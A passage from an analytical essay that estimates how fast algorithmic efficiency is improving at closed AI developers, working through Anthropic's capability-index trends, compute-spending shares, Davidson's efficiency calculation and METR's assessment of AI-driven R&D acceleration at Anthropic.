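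Reasoning models can move the two measures in opposite directions. The techniques behind them save pre-training compute, but the resulting models write many more tokens per answer. A study of training compute would record a large efficiency gain, while a study of prices might record a small gain or even a loss.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× per year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Among the best-value models, GPQA scores improved by 1.30 per year in log-odds, but by only 0.68 after the team controlled for the cost of running the test. About half of the improvement was therefore associated with higher spending on answers, and researchers who count only training compute could mistake some of it for algorithmic progress. On AIME, the same control reduced the improvement by less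 than a quarter.

Training and running efficiency may still improve at similar rates over several years, since some methods, such as mixtures of experts, help with both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that Gundlach and colleagues' price-based figure of 3.2× per year is close to estimates for pre-training, and treats the two as agreeing. But its 90% interval runs from 1.5× to 6.8×, so the figure would also have been compatible with training efficiency improving half or twice as fast. And because the figure comes from open models, the agreement is weak evidence about whether training and running costs fall together at OpenAI or Anthropic.

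## Capability trends, compute spending and reports from inside closed developers

Prices mostly reflect what it costs to run a model. Test scores set against compute come closer to training efficiency, and closed developers publish their scores. The residual method takes a developer's yearly gain in capability, subtracts the part that extra training compute should have produced, and credits the rest to better methods and data. In multiples:

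annual efficiency factor = 10^(points gained per year / points per tenfold compute) ÷ yearly growth in training compute

The first term is the growth in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues applied much the same method to METR's time horizons, pooling data from many developers. Anthropic has published enough about its scores for outsiders to try the method on one closed developer.

### Anthropic's score trend

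Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. AECI combines public benchmarks with internal ones, so one point on it may not equal one point on Epoch AI's scale.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores, with a break between them. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, scores rose 15.5 points per year before it and 28.8 after, 1.86 times as fast. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, they rose 15.7 points per year before and 67.4 after, 4.3 times as fast. The steeper estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came out only two months after Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. The break at Opus 4.5 is therefore safer to use, though it too relies on few models.

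Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold each year, in line with its spending on compute. The efficiency factor then depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth:

| Points per tenfold compute | Efficiency factor at 15.5 points per year | At 28.8 points per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.4 (Llama 3.1) | 66× | 7,900× |
| 9 (average of Meta's three families) | 13× | 400× |
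| 10.7 (Llama 2) | 7× | 120× |
| 14.4 (chosen to give 3× on the older trend) | 3× | 25× |

The figures in the last column are very hard to believe, whichever of Meta's slopes is used. At 400× per year, Anthropic could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model a year later with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Meta's slopes may be wrong for Anthropic, especially since they come from Epoch AI's scale instead of AECI. The last row instead assumes that Anthropic improved at a conventional 3× per year before the break, and the rate after the break is still 25×. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to account for all of the additional growth in capability, so a moderate acceleration in scores implies a very large one in efficiency.

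### Why company spending is a poor stand-in for a training run

The estimate of fourfold annual growth in compute spending comes from Josh You of Epoch AI. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, he puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Annualized, that is an increase of about 92× in roughly three years. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3× per year.

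These totals include computation for customers as well as research. Within research and development, the run that produces a finished model takes only a small part of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the following shares:

| Developer | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
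| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from each model's training compute, chip rental prices and likely utilization. They compared each period's spending with models released a quarter later, because developers pay for compute before they release the model.

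The shares are rough. One model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%. The shares are also based on spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

To get from spending to the size of a training run, an analyst needs two more factors:

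growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in the run's share × growth in compute per dollar

If spending grows fourfold per year, computing power becomes 1.43× cheaper per year and the training run's share of spending stays the same, training compute grows 5.7× per year. It grows 2.9× if the share halves and 11× if the share doubles. With the average slope from Meta's models, Anthropic's older trend of 15.5 points per year then implies an efficiency factor of 9× if the share is steady, 18× if it halves and 4.6× if it doubles. The newer trend implies about 140× even if the share doubles. Uncertainty about compute can therefore explain much of the disagreement over the older rate, but the newer rate remains unusually high in all three cases.

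The training compute of individual models also doesn't rise steadily with spending. By outside estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only about 1.2 times as much training compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released eight months earlier. Spending that grows fourfold a year would have grown by a factor of 2.5 in that time. Opus 4 followed three months later, with an estimated four to five times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A residual calculated over a single year therefore depends heavily on which of these releases it includes.

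Counting spending on experiments as training compute also creates a conceptual problem. Developers find better methods through experiments, so this spending is an input to algorithmic progress, and counting it this way would subtract part of what caused the efficiency gain from the gain itself.

Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic would bring better data on spending. The filings for these offerings could show the total spent on research compute. However, the estimates of what Z.ai and MiniMax spent on final training runs relied mostly on published details of their models, and Anthropic does not publish such details about its own.

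Anthropic said in its 2026 filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out its safety commitments, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). To meet the threshold, capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI and not from more compute or other inputs. A company has to be careful about what it tells prospective investors, so the statement is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview. But the threshold concerns acceleration, so a company could meet it from almost any starting rate of efficiency improvement.

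### Developers that speed up at different times

The blogger nostalgebraist has observed that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. This is a problem for studies that treat the frontier as a single series of the best model at each date.

Two hypothetical developers both start at 100 points. The first gains 20 points in one year and 10 in the next, while the second gains 10 and then 20, so both finish at 130. The best available score rises from 100 to 120 and then to 130, which shows a slowdown in the second year. It doesn't reflect the second developer's doubled pace that year because that developer was still catching up.

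When the lead passes from one developer to another, the gain in the combined series reflects differences in both their methods and their compute budgets. Subtracting average compute growth from that gain may misattribute the effect of the new leader's larger budget to better methods, or the reverse. Following each developer separately avoids this problem but leaves very few models per series, so a fitted break such as Anthropic's can depend on one release.

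### Rates that insiders have stated

In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4× per year. Anthropic's scaling policy has used an informal figure of 3× for gains from post-training. It isn't clear whether Amodei's 4× includes these gains. If it doesn't, and both figures are yearly rates, together they imply about 12× per year.

The highest figure in circulation comes from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), in which Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought mentions hearing rumours of efficiency gains of 10× per year. A rumour without a named company or method is weak evidence, and none of these figures is outside the range of the public studies. They also don't independently check the best guess of 10× that Anson Ho made for Epoch AI, because Ho had already taken into account figures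 from people at the leading companies.

More usefully, Davidson explains how a company could calculate such a rate. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods. Using a scaling curve that predicts how well its 2025 methods would do with more compute, the company estimates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new methods needed 3 × 10²⁵, so the gain is about 3.3×.

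Outsiders can't make this comparison, and even the company makes it partly by extrapolating. In the example, it extends the 2025 curve to ten times the compute of the largest model it trained with those methods.

Davidson is concerned that the calculation includes a benefit of growing compute. Some methods work better at larger scale, so part of the 3.3× exists only because the company tripled its compute between the two models. He therefore suggests a second calculation, in which the company trains a model with the 2026 methods but only the 2025 compute, 10²⁵ FLOP. In his example, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain is 2.5×.

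The two answers suit different purposes. The first shows how much compute the new methods saved on the actual flagship. The second shows how much they would have saved if compute had stayed the same, which is what Davidson wants to know. He is asking whether AI systems that take over AI research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. The answer in many models depends on the ratio

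r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If the first calculation inflates the numerator, runaway progress looks more likely than it is.

He expects the inflation to be small because he assumes companies measure their progress every few months. A method that helps more at scale can then gain only from the growth in compute since the last measurement. The inflation would be much larger if a company compared today's flagship model with methods from several years ago. In another of his hypothetical examples, mixtures of experts cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at the scale where researchers discover them, and by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold.

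If the rumoured 10× came from the first calculation and shrank in the same proportion as Davidson's example, it would become 7.5×, which is still high. Dependence on scale is therefore not a strong reason to dismiss the rumour. A better reason is that we do not know who made the measurement or what they measured.

Davidson asks companies to publish this kind of data. The second calculation uses the scaling curve for the old methods and the score of the new methods at the old amount of compute. It extends the old curve to only 2.5 times the previous flagship's compute, instead of ten times, so it should be more reliable. But it requires an additional training run as large as that flagship's, or a smaller run if the company accepts a result from a smaller scale.

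### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more inside information than any study of public models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

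*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which also includes metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

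METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It calls this highly uncertain and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The published evidence is mainly the AECI trend:

| Analysis of the AECI trend since October 2025 | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
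| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |

Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration to about 1.9×, from the roughly 1.7× that Anthropic had published in an earlier system card. Most of the acceleration was therefore already visible in Anthropic's published figures. To place unreleased models on the timeline, METR could use the date most Anthropic employees got access to them. This reduces the distortion caused when a developer holds back a finished model.

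The drop to 1.4× with all developers included is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Nostalgebraist's observation suggests another explanation, that other developers sped up before October 2025. If so, their gains would raise the earlier rate and make the later acceleration look smaller, even if Anthropic's own acceleration were entirely real.

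METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In Anthropic's April figures, the newer slope of 28.8 points per year is 1.9 times the older slope of 15.5, but it would be only 1.4 times a more typical rate of 20. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing saturation, and most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) nonetheless considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

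Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR could still describe the kinds of information removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

So estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress that outside researchers have been trying to infer exist for at least one closed developer, and a team from outside the company has read them. They may not be decisive, since METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. But readers can't tell whether the estimates were closer to 3× or 30× per year.

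METR's independence is a reason to take its judgement seriously, with some reservations. It says that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

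An earlier episode shows how much can depend on a company's wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

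### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's April explanation of Mythos Preview, in which the company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR also found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

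METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why that makes the finding more striking. If training compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the growth of effective compute to double. Let w be the share of the earlier growth that came from better methods. The required speed-up in methods is then

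(1 + w) / w

This gives 3 if methods accounted for half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra uses the same range.

She then infers how much the researchers' labour has sped up. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in finding methods. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. She raises this to about 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

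Self-reports of this kind deserve little weight. Kwa (2026) points to METR's trial with open-source programmers in early 2025, who thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, instead starts from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

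increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8×

Assuming that code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other hardly changes the result. Code quality matters more. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, and speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to about 2×. Kwa settles on 2.5×, and says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

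This implies a smaller acceleration than METR found. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Multiplying labour by 2.5 makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast if research compute is unchanged. If software accounted for half of capability growth, total progress would be only 1.3 times as fast, compared with METR's 1.9. But Kwa's estimate is from the spring and covers only help with coding, so AI may well have been contributing more by October.

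Research compute could also account for some of the difference. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because most research compute goes to experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more compute for testing their ideas. If labour and research compute both double, progress also doubles under Greenblatt's formula, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, and that this favours regulations restricting research compute.

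The argument assumes that Anthropic scaled up its experiments in proportion to AI's help. If compute for experiments was scarce or increasingly expensive, the company would have added less compute. If research compute grew by only the square root of the increase in labour, AI's share of the 80% would be 57%.

Epoch AI's spending figures don't show whether growth in research compute helped to accelerate progress. By Greenblatt's formula, fourfold growth would make progress 1.9 times as fast, which happens to equal METR's main estimate. But Anthropic's compute was also growing before October 2025. Cotra explains that growth in labour and compute used to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which kept progress steady. Research compute would help to explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than its old trend, and an average growth rate since 2023 can't show whether it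 did.

AI and research compute both improve efficiency by producing better methods, so the efficiency of the resulting models doesn't depend on which was responsible. The cause does affect how long a faster rate of progress could last. If research compute explains much of the faster rate, sustaining it depends on Anthropic continuing to buy or reassign large amounts of compute.

### From faster progress to an efficiency factor

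Efficiency compounds, so if methods used to improve 3× per year and now improve twice as fast, they improve 9× per year, not 2× or 6×, because they make two years of progress in one. If total capability growth doubles instead, the efficiency factor increases by even more.

Let c be the yearly growth in training compute, a the old efficiency factor and s the acceleration in capability growth. If c stays the same, then

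new efficiency factor = (c × a)^s / c

The formula doesn't need to know how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth, because the old trend provides the scale. With training compute growing fourfold a year, METR's different results imply:

| Acceleration in capability growth | Old factor 2× | Old factor 3× | Old factor 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× (lowest alternative analysis) | 2.5× | 3.8× | 14× |
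| 1.4× (all developers included) | 4.6× | 8.1× | 44× |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 13× | 28× | 280× |
| 2.9× (highest alternative analysis) | 100× | 340× | 11,000× |

METR's main estimate implies at least 13× per year with any of these starting rates, more than the rumoured 10×. Anthropic's methods may have improved this fast since late 2025. A less dramatic explanation is that a given AECI gain no longer represents the same increase in effective compute. A method that greatly improves performance on the tasks in the index could raise the score more than an equivalent increase in training compute would. Newer models may also use more compute when they answer.

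The lower rows are therefore not credible as literal estimates of training efficiency, and the table is better evidence of the direction of change than of its size. An acceleration at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute suggests that its methods or data have been improving faster than before, unless changes in the benchmarks or in inference compute explain the whole effect. It doesn't show that they are improving faster than open developers' methods or data, because the comparison is with Anthropic's own past.

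Anthropic has proposed publishing more about its internal progress. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. If the allocation figures separate final training runs from experiments, outsiders could use them to estimate growth in training compute from company spending. None of the three measurements compares new training methods with old ones at equal compute, as Davidson's calculation would.
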